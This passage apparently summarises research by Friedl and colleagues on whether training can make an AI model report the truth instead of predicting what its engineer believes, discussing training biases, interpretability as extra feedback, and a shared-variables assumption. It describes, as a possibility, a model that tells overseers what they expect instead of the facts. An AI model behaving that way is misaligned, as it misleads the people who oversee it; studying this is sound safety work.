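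The second theorem doesn't account for the biases of real training, which might favor the truth. Predicting the engineer requires knowledge of both the programs and the engineer's blind spots, while answering truthfully requires only knowledge of the programs. Yet a model trained on a lot of human writing may predict people's opinions more easily than the facts. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as another possible source of feedback, since it could reveal something about a model's beliefs that its answers don't. Their analysis assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.
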